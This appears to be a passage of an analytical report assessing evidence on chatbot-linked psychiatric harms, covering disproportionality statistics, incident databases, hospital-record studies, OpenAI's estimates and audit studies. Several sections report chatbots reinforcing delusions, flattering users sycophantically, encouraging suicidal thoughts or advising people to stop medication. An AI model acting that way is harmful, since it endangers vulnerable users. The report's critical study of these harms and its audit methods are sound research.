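Before reports can be counted together, they must use the same terms for the same things. Lopez and colleagues converted drug names to a standard list and coded the harms with MedDRA, the medical dictionary that regulators use. One set of 55,177 cases contained 4,668 drugs and 9,168 kinds of harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) treats such coding as a precondition for automatic screening.

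Coded reports give four counts for any pair of product and harm:

| | Harm of interest | All other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe two common ways to compare these counts. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the harm's share of the reports about one product, divided by its share of the reports about all other products:

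PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

Both ratios are close to 1 when the harm is no more common among reports about the drug than among reports about other products. A large part of their appeal is that they don't require the number of people who took the drug, because the reports about other products serve as the comparison. The European Medicines Agency assumes that these reports cover a varied mix of products, most of which don't cause the harm, so they show how often it is reported by coincidence.

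Regulators then set a threshold. A common threshold for the ROR is at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. For the PRR, a common threshold is at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a test of whether chance could explain the difference) of at least 4.

A pair that passes is only a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Someone still has to check whether the harm is already known and read the reports to see whether they suggest a cause. The PRR formula compares reports, not patients, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk. The European Medicines Agency cites research in which higher ratios tended to go with higher risks, but Cutroneo and colleagues call the correlation weak. They criticize the many published studies that use these ratios to estimate how common a harm is or to rank drugs by safety, a practice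 known as "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

The method can also produce absurd results. *OpenVigil FDA*, which describes a tool for searching the FDA's reports, gives the example of paroxetine, an antidepressant that the statistics link to depression. Some reporters had probably entered the reason for the treatment as a side effect, and others were reporting that the drug had not worked. Chatbot reports could easily contain the same mistake, for example by listing a man's suicidal thoughts as an effect of ChatGPT when they were his reason for turning to it.

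### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 coded reports about chatbots, of which 1,000 concern a product called Chatbot X. The product and all the figures are fictional.

| | Psychosis | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |
| Other chatbots | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

PRR = (12 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (90 ÷ 9,000) = 1.2% ÷ 1.0% = 1.2

ROR = (12 × 8,910) ÷ (988 × 90) = 1.2

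The usual formula for the ROR's confidence interval, which *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* applies to two cancer drugs, is:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

Here it gives 0.66 to 2.20. The interval includes 1, so the regulator has no reason to single out Chatbot X.

A newspaper then runs a long story about a user of Chatbot X who became psychotic. Over the next month, 38 more people report that they became psychotic while using it. All of them fell ill before the story appeared and would never have reported it otherwise, so neither the chatbot nor its users' health has changed. But Chatbot X now has 50 reports of psychosis out of 1,038:

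PRR = (50 ÷ 1,038) ÷ (90 ÷ 9,000) = 4.8% ÷ 1.0% = 4.8

ROR = (50 × 8,910) ÷ (988 × 90) = 5.0, with an interval from 3.5 to 7.1

Chatbot X now passes both thresholds easily. Other kinds of publicity would have had much less effect:

| Situation | Psychosis reports, Chatbot X | Psychosis reports, other chatbots | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any publicity | 12 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 1.2 |
| Story about psychosis and Chatbot X | 50 of 1,038 | 90 of 9,000 | 4.8 |
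| Stories about psychosis and chatbots in general, which quadruple such reports | 48 of 1,036 | 360 of 9,270 | 1.2 |
| Stories about Chatbot X in general, which double all reports about it | 24 of 2,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 1.2 |

The ratio is therefore better than a raw count, which rises in all three cases. But the ratio is misleading when publicity links one product to one harm, as coverage of ChatGPT and psychosis has.

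A more basic weakness of the example is that it compares chatbots only with one another. If every chatbot doubled its users' risk of psychosis, the reports would double for Chatbot X and for its competitors, and the PRR would stay at 1.2. To find a harm that all chatbots cause, a regulator would also need reports about other products that people use for hours at a time, such as social media and video games.

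### Missing, stimulated and duplicate reports

Most drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions. If under-reporting is equal across all products and harms, it has little effect on a PRR because it affects both shares alike. It is a much bigger problem for estimating how many people a product has harmed.

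Chatbot harms probably go unreported even more often than drug reactions. Doctors know they should report a suspected side effect and where to send the report. Few have a similar routine for reporting chatbot harms, and many would not think to ask whether a patient uses a chatbot.

Stimulated reporting is the opposite problem, in which publicity or an official warning prompts people to report. In an extreme case in New Zealand, the maker of a thyroid medicine, Eltroxin, changed the tablets' inactive ingredients in 2007 but kept the active ingredient the same. Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie wrote in the *BMJ* that reports of side effects rose from 14 in about 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but the change in ingredients is very unlikely to explain an increase of that size.

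Reports can also increase because more people use a product. The European Medicines Agency lists rapid growth in use after a launch among the innocent explanations for such an increase, along with unfounded safety scares and duplicate reports. All three could apply to chatbots, whose user numbers grew quickly in the same months that newspapers began covering "AI psychosis".

Duplicates arise when a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer each report the same event. Lopez and colleagues kept only the latest or most complete record for each report number. This removes old versions of a report, but it would not remove duplicates when two people reported the same illness under different numbers.

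Repetition is much more common in news-based collections. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) that covered only 962 incidents, one of which had 58 reports. The AIID's editors group reports of the same incident under a single entry, so the repetition does not inflate totals as long as researchers count incidents rather than articles.

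### What AI databases lack

Database size is probably not the main obstacle to using the drug method on AI incidents. Cutroneo and colleagues mention the method's use on databases with as few as 500 reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. They counted another 9,218 in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, along with 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident.

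These databases lack a suitable background for comparison. Richards and colleagues found that typical AIID entries range from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams, which don't help in deciding whether psychosis is unusually common among ChatGPT's users. Minor complaints are missing too. Drug databases contain many reports of headaches and rashes, which make a report of liver failure stand out. People rarely report a dull chatbot answer to an incident database, and newspapers would not cover one.

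The databases also describe incidents differently. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AIID with another public collection, AIAAIC, and found only six fields in common: a number, a title, a description, a date, and the system's developer and deployer. The AIID had no field for the country or sector, and AIAAIC had none for the people harmed. Neither used a standard medical vocabulary such as MedDRA, so "psychosis", "delusional spiral" and "mental breakdown" could be three names for the same harm.

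### From a harm to an incident record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach somebody willing to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

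Losses compound from one stage to the next. If each of the six filters let through half of the cases that reached it, only one case in 64 would end up in the database. Consider a woman in a small Polish town who becomes psychotic after weeks of talking to a chatbot. Her doctor may never ask about the chatbot. If he does, he will record it in a confidential file, and no journalist will hear of her unless she or her family wants publicity. By contrast, the case of an American teenager whose parents sue OpenAI will get through every filter within days.

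Mengesha and colleagues expect news-based databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harms to individuals who speak English and have the means to complain. Slow harms are likely to be missing, especially when AI's involvement is hard to detect. Suicides and violent crimes linked to chatbots are therefore more likely to appear than months of poor sleep, a damaged marriage or a quiet decision to stop taking medication.

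A small group of people also determines much of what enters the AIID. In data from May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that the top seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the 657 incidents. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may cover many people, but four named individuals accounted for about half of the incidents. Richards and colleagues report that the most active submitters are, or have been, AIID editors. The most common news sources were all American or British, with *The Guardian* first. A rise in recorded chatbot incidents could therefore result from one editor's new interest in the subject.

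The OECD monitor avoids this by using language models to sort news stories automatically, but it groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an old event may appear as a new incident. A death that leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement could be counted as four incidents.

### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find a trend in these reports. They argue that a raw count mixes together how readily people report harm, how many people use the product, and how often using it leads to harm. They therefore estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each has grown.

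The main example is a count of conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. This count measures bad replies and doesn't show how many people came to harm.

In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching entries for 2024, both about suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite stories about many users. The model also estimated how many instances each entry covered, and these estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

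Two composite stories accounted for nearly all of the jump. One was about chatbot personas that appeared to promote self-harm and other dangers. The other was about OpenAI's statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. That number should not have counted, because a user can show such signs without having received a bad reply.

The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing composite stories and duplicates, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one case for 2024 and three for 2025. So a researcher answering the same question for 2025 could report 3, 6, 12, 77 or 110,025, depending on the database and what counts as a case.

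Mengesha and colleagues treat the AIID counts as a lower limit and say that the counts show the same direction of change as their main estimate. This gives the counts more weight than their published procedure allows, because the analyst should abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two.

Their main estimate uses other data:

1. They estimated the number of Americans using any chatbot each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users in the US and its share of web traffic. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
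2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose chats explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that 60% of these conversations got a bad reply until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
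4. Exposure had tripled while harm had grown by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation had fallen by a little over 40%. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is roughly right.)

They call this pattern "Mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. The other possible verdicts are "Escalating", "Concentrating", "Receding" and "Unclassifiable". To allow for error, they ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. "Mitigating" came out at 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" at 31.6% and "Escalating" at 9.8%. These percentages depend on the error factors, which they describe as rough estimates.

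### How much depends on OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's 0.15% figure doesn't affect the verdict, because Mengesha and colleagues apply it to both years. It cancels out in the comparison, so growth in exposure equals growth in users. Harm per conversation is the average share of bad replies, which falls from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. The verdict therefore depends on the assumed rates of 60%, 20% and 8%, which come from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

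OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company chose test conversations likely to produce bad replies, and warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high. The trend could still be right if the tests overstate every model's failures to the same degree, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that.

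The 60% rate for the period before August 2025 is particularly doubtful. OpenAI reports that when clinicians compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer bad replies from GPT-5. A fall from 60% to 8% would be a reduction of 87%. If 8% is right for the October model, a 52% reduction implies a rate of about 17% for GPT-4o.

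If the calculation uses 17% and assumes that user numbers grew steadily during 2025, the average share of bad replies falls only from 17% to about 14%, and the number of bad conversations grows by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 1.7. The clinicians and the automated tests judged different conversations, so 17% is not necessarily a better figure than 60%. But a fall from 17% to about 14% is too small to support a confident verdict of "Mitigating".

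The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI's models improved during the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsafe replies fell between the August and October versions, from 12.6% to 6.7% in one set of self-harm tests and from 19.5% to 11.0% in another. Moore and colleagues, who don't work for OpenAI, replayed real users' logs and also found that the later GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o.

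None of this shows what happened with other chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues apply OpenAI's rates to the whole market, although they report that OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years. They acknowledge that this could hide differences between products, and that Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. The trend could have been quite different for Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers and figures in several of the best-known suicide cases.

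The AIID also provides less independent support than it seems to, because its incident count and the main estimate partly share a source. One of the two stories behind the count's jump in 2025 was a report of OpenAI's statement.

### Support groups and official complaints

Etienne Brisson, founder of the support group the Human Line Project, told Harrison Dupré for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that the findings of Moore and colleagues' study were "consistent with what we have seen in the 350 cases" submitted to the group. This is weak confirmation, because the group supplied many of the study's logs and some of the same people are probably in both collections.

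The 350 cases still show that the well-known stories are not the only ones, and researchers could look through them for details that recur, such as a chatbot advising people to stop their medication. But researchers can't use them to estimate how common the problem is, because someone who talked to ChatGPT all night without ill effects has no reason to report it.

Consumer complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission are closer to a drug regulator's data. *WIRED* magazine used a public-records request to obtain 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters, such as trouble cancelling a subscription. At least seven alleged serious psychological harm, including delusions and paranoia. One came from a mother in Utah who said ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his prescribed medication.

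The routine complaints make this collection more informative because they provide some of the background that incident databases lack. With coded complaints about Gemini, Claude and other online services, a researcher could fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table. But with only seven reports of serious harm, a few more or fewer could change the result. All seven date from March 2025 or later, although ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. That could reflect a change in the product, more users or more publicity, and the complaints alone aren't enough to tell which.

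### Seventy-one articles about 36 cases

Many cases in other collections come from newspapers. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News for stories about people who had a psychiatric crisis linked to a chatbot. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, which described 36 separate cases.

The abstract reports suicide as the outcome in "35/61" cases, but the 61 are articles with a recorded outcome. There were only 36 cases in total, and many ended in hospital or in some other way. A death that five newspapers covered would count five times. The fatality rates of 90.5% for cases involving minors and 48.6% for adults are also based on articles. These figures reflect what newspapers covered, and newspapers write more about the death of a child.

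The drug method could easily go wrong here, as we can see by treating articles as reports. Suicide was the outcome in eight of the ten articles about Character.AI and in 27 of the other 51, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 1.5. But all ten Character.AI articles were about minors, and several could be about the same child, so the ratio has almost nothing to do with how dangerous Character.AI is.

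Chung and colleagues tell us more about the quality of the evidence. In the 61 articles where they recorded the main evidence, it was chat logs or screenshots in 34 and police or medical documents in one. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation. Of the 45 articles where they recorded legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Lawsuits give journalists names, documents and a reason to publish, so the cases that reach the news are often those in which a family suffered a terrible loss and had a lawyer.

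The dates also suggest that coverage comes in waves. Chung and colleagues accepted articles from November 2022 onwards, but all 71 appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. They screened only the first 100 results for each search, and Google News may favour recent stories, so earlier coverage may not have been rare. The clustering is a good reason not to infer a trend in harm from the dates of news articles.

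### A review of 35 "cases"

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes its material as "35 clinical cases" in which chatbot use was associated with new or worse symptoms. Its table has 35 numbered entries, but most of them are not cases.

Only five of the cases describe a single patient. They include Ms. A, the man with bromide poisoning and the young man who confided in "Noah". Case 17 is a 2023 commentary that predicted chatbots might feed delusions. Case 15 tested ChatGPT on three made-up patients. Case 32 is a study of 36,070 users of Woebot, a therapy app, that found they formed a bond with it. Case 34 dates from 2005, before ChatGPT existed. The entry for a survey of 1,004 Chinese students lists psychotic symptoms, but the findings in the same row are about depression and dependence on chatbots.

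Abesadze and colleagues label each entry's type of evidence and say that opinion pieces are not equivalent to clinical evidence, so a careful reader can work out what the 35 are. Someone who reads only the abstract would think there were 35 patients.

Other entries each cover several people. Case 6 is Moore and colleagues' study of 19 users, Case 7 describes three people with autism, Case 11 covers 38 psychiatric patients, and Case 13 is the media review of 36 cases. Together with the five single patients, that makes at most 101 people. The true number is probably lower because some people may be counted twice. A 14-year-old boy in Case 7 who died by suicide may well be in the media review too, since eight of its articles concern the suicide of a minor who used Character.AI.

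### How one person can become twelve

Suppose a man becomes delusional while using ChatGPT, recovers and decides to warn others. He is fictional, but real cases could take any of the routes in the table.

| Collection | How he gets there | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Human Line Project | He submits his story | 1 |
| Study of chat logs | He shares his log with researchers | 1 |
| FTC complaints | His wife files a complaint | 1 |
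| Review of news articles | Three newspapers cover him, some weeks apart | 3 |
| OECD monitor | The three articles fall outside its four-day window | 3 |
| AIID | Editors group the articles into one incident | 1 |
| Review of published research | It includes both the log study and the news review | 2 |
| **Total** | | **12** |

Anyone who added up these collections would count him twelve times. The entries would appear to confirm one another, but they all depend on the same chat log and on what he and his wife said. If he had left out an important conversation, every entry would have the same gap.

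Researchers could find many such duplicates by matching ages, dates, places and chatbot names, but privacy often prevents this. Some of the logs in Moore and colleagues' study lack identifying details, so an outsider can hardly tell how many of the study's 19 users are also among the 36 cases in the news.

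## What studies with known populations or comparison conditions found

Hospital records avoid two of the problems with collected stories. The total number of patients is known, and each patient has one record number, so the same person can't be counted more than once. Research teams in Denmark and Tennessee have searched such records for patients whose chatbot use seemed to make them worse.

### The Danish records

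Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard used the records of the public psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, 53,974 patients had at least one contact with these services, and staff wrote more than 10.7 million notes about them. The team searched the notes for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each. They got the variants by asking ChatGPT how people misspell its name (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

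The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read the notes, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged the notes of 38 patients compatible with harm from a chatbot. The main problem was delusions in 11 of these patients, suicidality or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. The other 16 had less common problems, such as mania and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

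The test for harm was broad, requiring only that chatbot use "potentially" contributed to the illness. The examples given to the assessors included a delusion about a chatbot and a patient asking one about suicide methods. Harm could therefore include cases such as a man who used ChatGPT for work and came to fear that it was spying on him, or a woman who asked about suicide methods and got the number of a crisis line.

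Olsen and colleagues state that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without a chatbot. Østergaard went further in Aarhus University's *New research*, saying that "we now know enough to say" that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness. This is reasonable as advice to be careful, but 38 sets of notes are not enough to establish it as a finding.

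Other accounts left out the caution entirely. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), states that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", although Olsen and colleagues reported no deaths. The entry's AI-generated summary also calls it a study of 54,000 patients, which is misleading because the researchers read notes about the chatbot use of only 126.

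### The Vanderbilt records

Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center posted *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* as a preprint in June 2026, and *JAMA Psychiatry* published it in October. They began the work after seeing more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

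They searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that had nothing to do with AI or where the main diagnosis did not include psychosis. That left 73 patients. Three raters read the notes and divided them into three groups:

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis", linked to chatbot use | 28 | 17 (61%) |
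| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis were among 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt in that period, a rate of about 13 per 100,000. The Danish figure for delusions is similar, at 20 per 100,000. Both totals include people treated for any condition, such as depression or anxiety, so these figures are not rates among chatbot users or people with psychosis.

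The third group adds the most useful information to what single cases could tell us. Its 28 patients had delusions about AI but showed no sign of using it, and just as many patients had AI psychosis. Counting every delusion about AI as a chatbot harm would have doubled the total. Some of the 28 may have used a chatbot without telling anyone, though, so the groups are less clearly separated than they appear in the table.

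The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each case. The four categories match a scheme that Lehrer, in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, credits to Flathers, Roux and Torous. A catalyst brings on new symptoms in someone who was well, an amplifier worsens existing symptoms, a co-author develops a harmful story with the user, and an object is what the delusion is about. According to Lee's Korean article on the study, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026), the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, a catalyst in three and an object in about six, which leaves one for co-author.

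Seventeen patients were in a first episode, but the chatbot was a catalyst for only three. A first episode often starts with weeks of vague unease before diagnosis, which may explain the difference. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. On her account, people turn to the chatbot because they are already ill, and it then makes the illness worse.

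The high share of first episodes could also partly reflect how hospitals write notes. If Vanderbilt has treated a patient for ten years, nurses have had many chances to mention that he wrote his CV with ChatGPT, which would put him in the neutral group. A newly ill patient has a shorter file, written mostly during the crisis, when staff were asking what had changed in her life. The difference between 61% and 18% is also imprecise because there were only 17 neutral users.

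Psychiatric News reports that 24 of the 28 patients presented after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. About 57% of the study period came after the release, so about 16 cases would have fallen there if they were spread evenly. ChatGPT also gained many users in those two years, and doctors began to read about AI psychosis. Those changes could easily account for the other eight cases, so the timing is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks.

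### Why the counts run low, and what raters can't see

A case appears in these studies only if the patient mentions the chatbot, a clinician writes it down, and the note contains one of the search terms. Neither hospital system asked every patient about chatbots.

Surveys suggest that the notes miss most chatbot use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, from surveys of the public in Germany and Britain and of chatbot users in the United States. If only 10% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be about 5,400 people, but the search found 126. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but withhold what they told it.

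The choice of search terms also affects which patients a study finds. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of Vanderbilt's 28 AI psychosis patients (53.6%). The Danish search included both "ChatGPT" and "chatbot", but it would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or "Gemini".

So the true number of harmed patients could be much higher than 38. If chatbots had harmed 1% of the Danish patients (540 people) and one in 14 of those cases had reached the notes in searchable form, the team would have found the same 38. Østergaard calls his cases "the tip of the iceberg", and he may be right, but the data don't show how many are missing. He also thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes over time.

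Poor recording can make chatbots look more dangerous as well. Of the 126 Danish patients whose notes mention a chatbot, 30% had possible harm. At Vanderbilt, 28 of the 45 psychotic patients with documented chatbot use (62%) counted as cases of AI psychosis. Both percentages almost certainly far overstate the risk to users, because psychiatrists have much more reason to record that a chatbot told a patient he was a prophet than that it helped him with an everyday task like cooking.

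John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist and one of the three creators of the four-part scheme, had expected many such patients. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he says his experience in emergency departments and clinics is very different from the press reports. His impression conflicts with the one that prompted the Vanderbilt study. Both are clinical anecdotes, and a clinic will appear to have no such cases if nobody there asks about chatbots.

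Another objection is that the raters relied on what a doctor wrote after listening to a patient or a relative. If the note reads "became more paranoid after long talks with ChatGPT", three raters will probably agree that the chatbot was an amplifier. Their agreement would show that the note was clear, but not that the doctor had the order of events right or that the patient would have stayed calmer without the chatbot. Psychiatric News lists the rating system's lack of clinical validation among the study's limitations, but even with a validated system, raters could not tell how the patient would have done without the chatbot.

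Asking everyone the same questions would fix the counting problem with little effort. Karthik Sarma told UCSF Magazine that his group at UCSF is working on a questionnaire. It adapts the questions psychiatrists ask about gambling and adds new ones, such as whether the patient believes AI over human experts or can no longer complete tasks without it.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The largest population is ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that month that, in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health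 conversations* converted the first two figures into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to how each kind of distress appears in a conversation. Outside mental health experts reviewed the guides, and OpenAI then measured how often the signs they describe appeared in real use. OpenAI gives no error rates for the detection system in the announcement, but acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

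When signs of psychosis or mania are this rare, even a low error rate can make most flags false alarms. To illustrate with invented error rates, if 0.03% of users really show such signs, and the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else (one in 2,000), it would flag 0.024% of users correctly and about 0.05% incorrectly. About two-thirds of the people flagged would be false alarms. The system could also miss people, including anyone with psychosis who asks ChatGPT only about unrelated topics such as football.

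Even a perfect detector would measure how many users are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. If most callers to a crisis line were suicidal, that would not show that the line made them suicidal. Some of ChatGPT's users were ill before they started using it, and among 800 million people, roughly 210,000 would have a first psychotic episode each year even if ChatGPT had no effect.

The Danish figure, 38 of 53,974 patients, is also 0.07%, but this is a coincidence. It covers suspected harm to psychiatric patients over nearly three years, while the other figure covers signs of illness among the general public in one week.

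OpenAI warned that the estimates could change substantially as its methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable. Applying 0.07% to ChatGPT's larger user base in late 2026 would therefore be a guess. OpenAI could have learned more from its own data by following users who already showed signs of delusion when it moved them from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and checking whether those signs faded faster than they had in similar users a few months earlier. That comparison would have begun to measure an effect of the product.

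### Psychotic prompts and matched controls

Moore and colleagues studied real conversations but had nothing to compare them with. Researchers who write the prompts themselves can add a comparison, but their conversations don't involve real users.

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 prompts containing psychotic symptoms, based on an interview that clinicians use to identify people at risk of psychosis. They paired these with 79 neutral prompts of similar length and language. On 28 and 29 August 2025, they entered all 158 prompts into three versions of ChatGPT on its ordinary website and received 474 replies. Clinicians rated each reply completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

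Each result is an odds ratio, the odds of a worse rating after a psychotic prompt divided by the odds after a neutral one. Press reports tend to describe these ratios as "times more likely", as the preprint does, which exaggerates the difference when bad replies are common. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean if we assume that 5% of the replies to neutral prompts were less than fully appropriate.

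| Version | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Flawed replies to psychotic prompts, if 5% for neutral ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9.08 (4.24 to 21.02) | 32% |
| GPT-4o (paid) | 14.15 (6.12 to 37.23) | 43% |
| Free version | 43.37 (18.44 to 112.80) | 70% |

On that assumption, the free version would be about 14 times as likely to give a flawed reply to a psychotic prompt, rather than 43 times. That is still a very poor result, and it concerns the version that anyone can use without paying. (A separate analysis of all three versions together put the free version's odds ratio at about 26.)

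The controls rule out that ChatGPT gave poor replies to everything that week. They help less in judging how bad the replies to the psychotic prompts were, because a neutral question is hard to answer badly. A family doctor would probably also do worse with the psychotic prompts. The study would have been more useful if doctors or crisis-line volunteers had answered the same prompts and the raters had not known which replies came from people.

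In an exploratory analysis, ChatGPT did worse with grandiose or disorganised prompts than with delusional ones. This fits the published cases fairly well. Allan Brooks's supposed mathematical breakthrough and the spiritual awakening of Shah and Morrin's patient were both grandiose, and a chatbot can easily respond to a grandiose idea as if it were an exciting project.

Each prompt was a single message, so the test can't show what happens after days of conversation. OpenAI had also released at least two newer versions of ChatGPT by the time *JAMA Psychiatry* published the study in March 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

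### SIM-VAIL's 810 simulated conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges using a system called SIM-VAIL. One language model plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model scores the replies for risk. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

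The 30 simulated users each had a different combination of one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

Concerning replies were most common with simulated psychosis and mania. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude models had played the users and scored the conversations, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. They did not retest the other chatbots this way, so the 1.9 can't be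 compared directly with their scores. But a separate OpenAI judge scored the conversations much as the Claude judge had, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking.

The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots' scores were significantly lower. They conclude that the risk is specific to vulnerable users. That may be true, but a chatbot also has less opportunity to harm a healthy user who wants encouragement for a business plan than a manic user who hasn't slept.

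Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Some of this rise comes from the design, because the model playing the user had instructions to draw out a failure and could end the conversation once it got one. Many conversations therefore stopped at their worst point, whereas ordinary users don't usually set out to make a chatbot fail and leave once it does.

A follow-up experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took conversations in which the chatbot had given a seriously concerning reply, replaced that reply with a safer one, and let both versions continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning in the edited version, by about 0.4 points on average, and the difference lasted for the five turns they measured. The two versions were identical up to that reply, so the reply must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than any user's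 log can provide that a chatbot's bad replies lead to more bad replies, although the effect is small and a program played the user.

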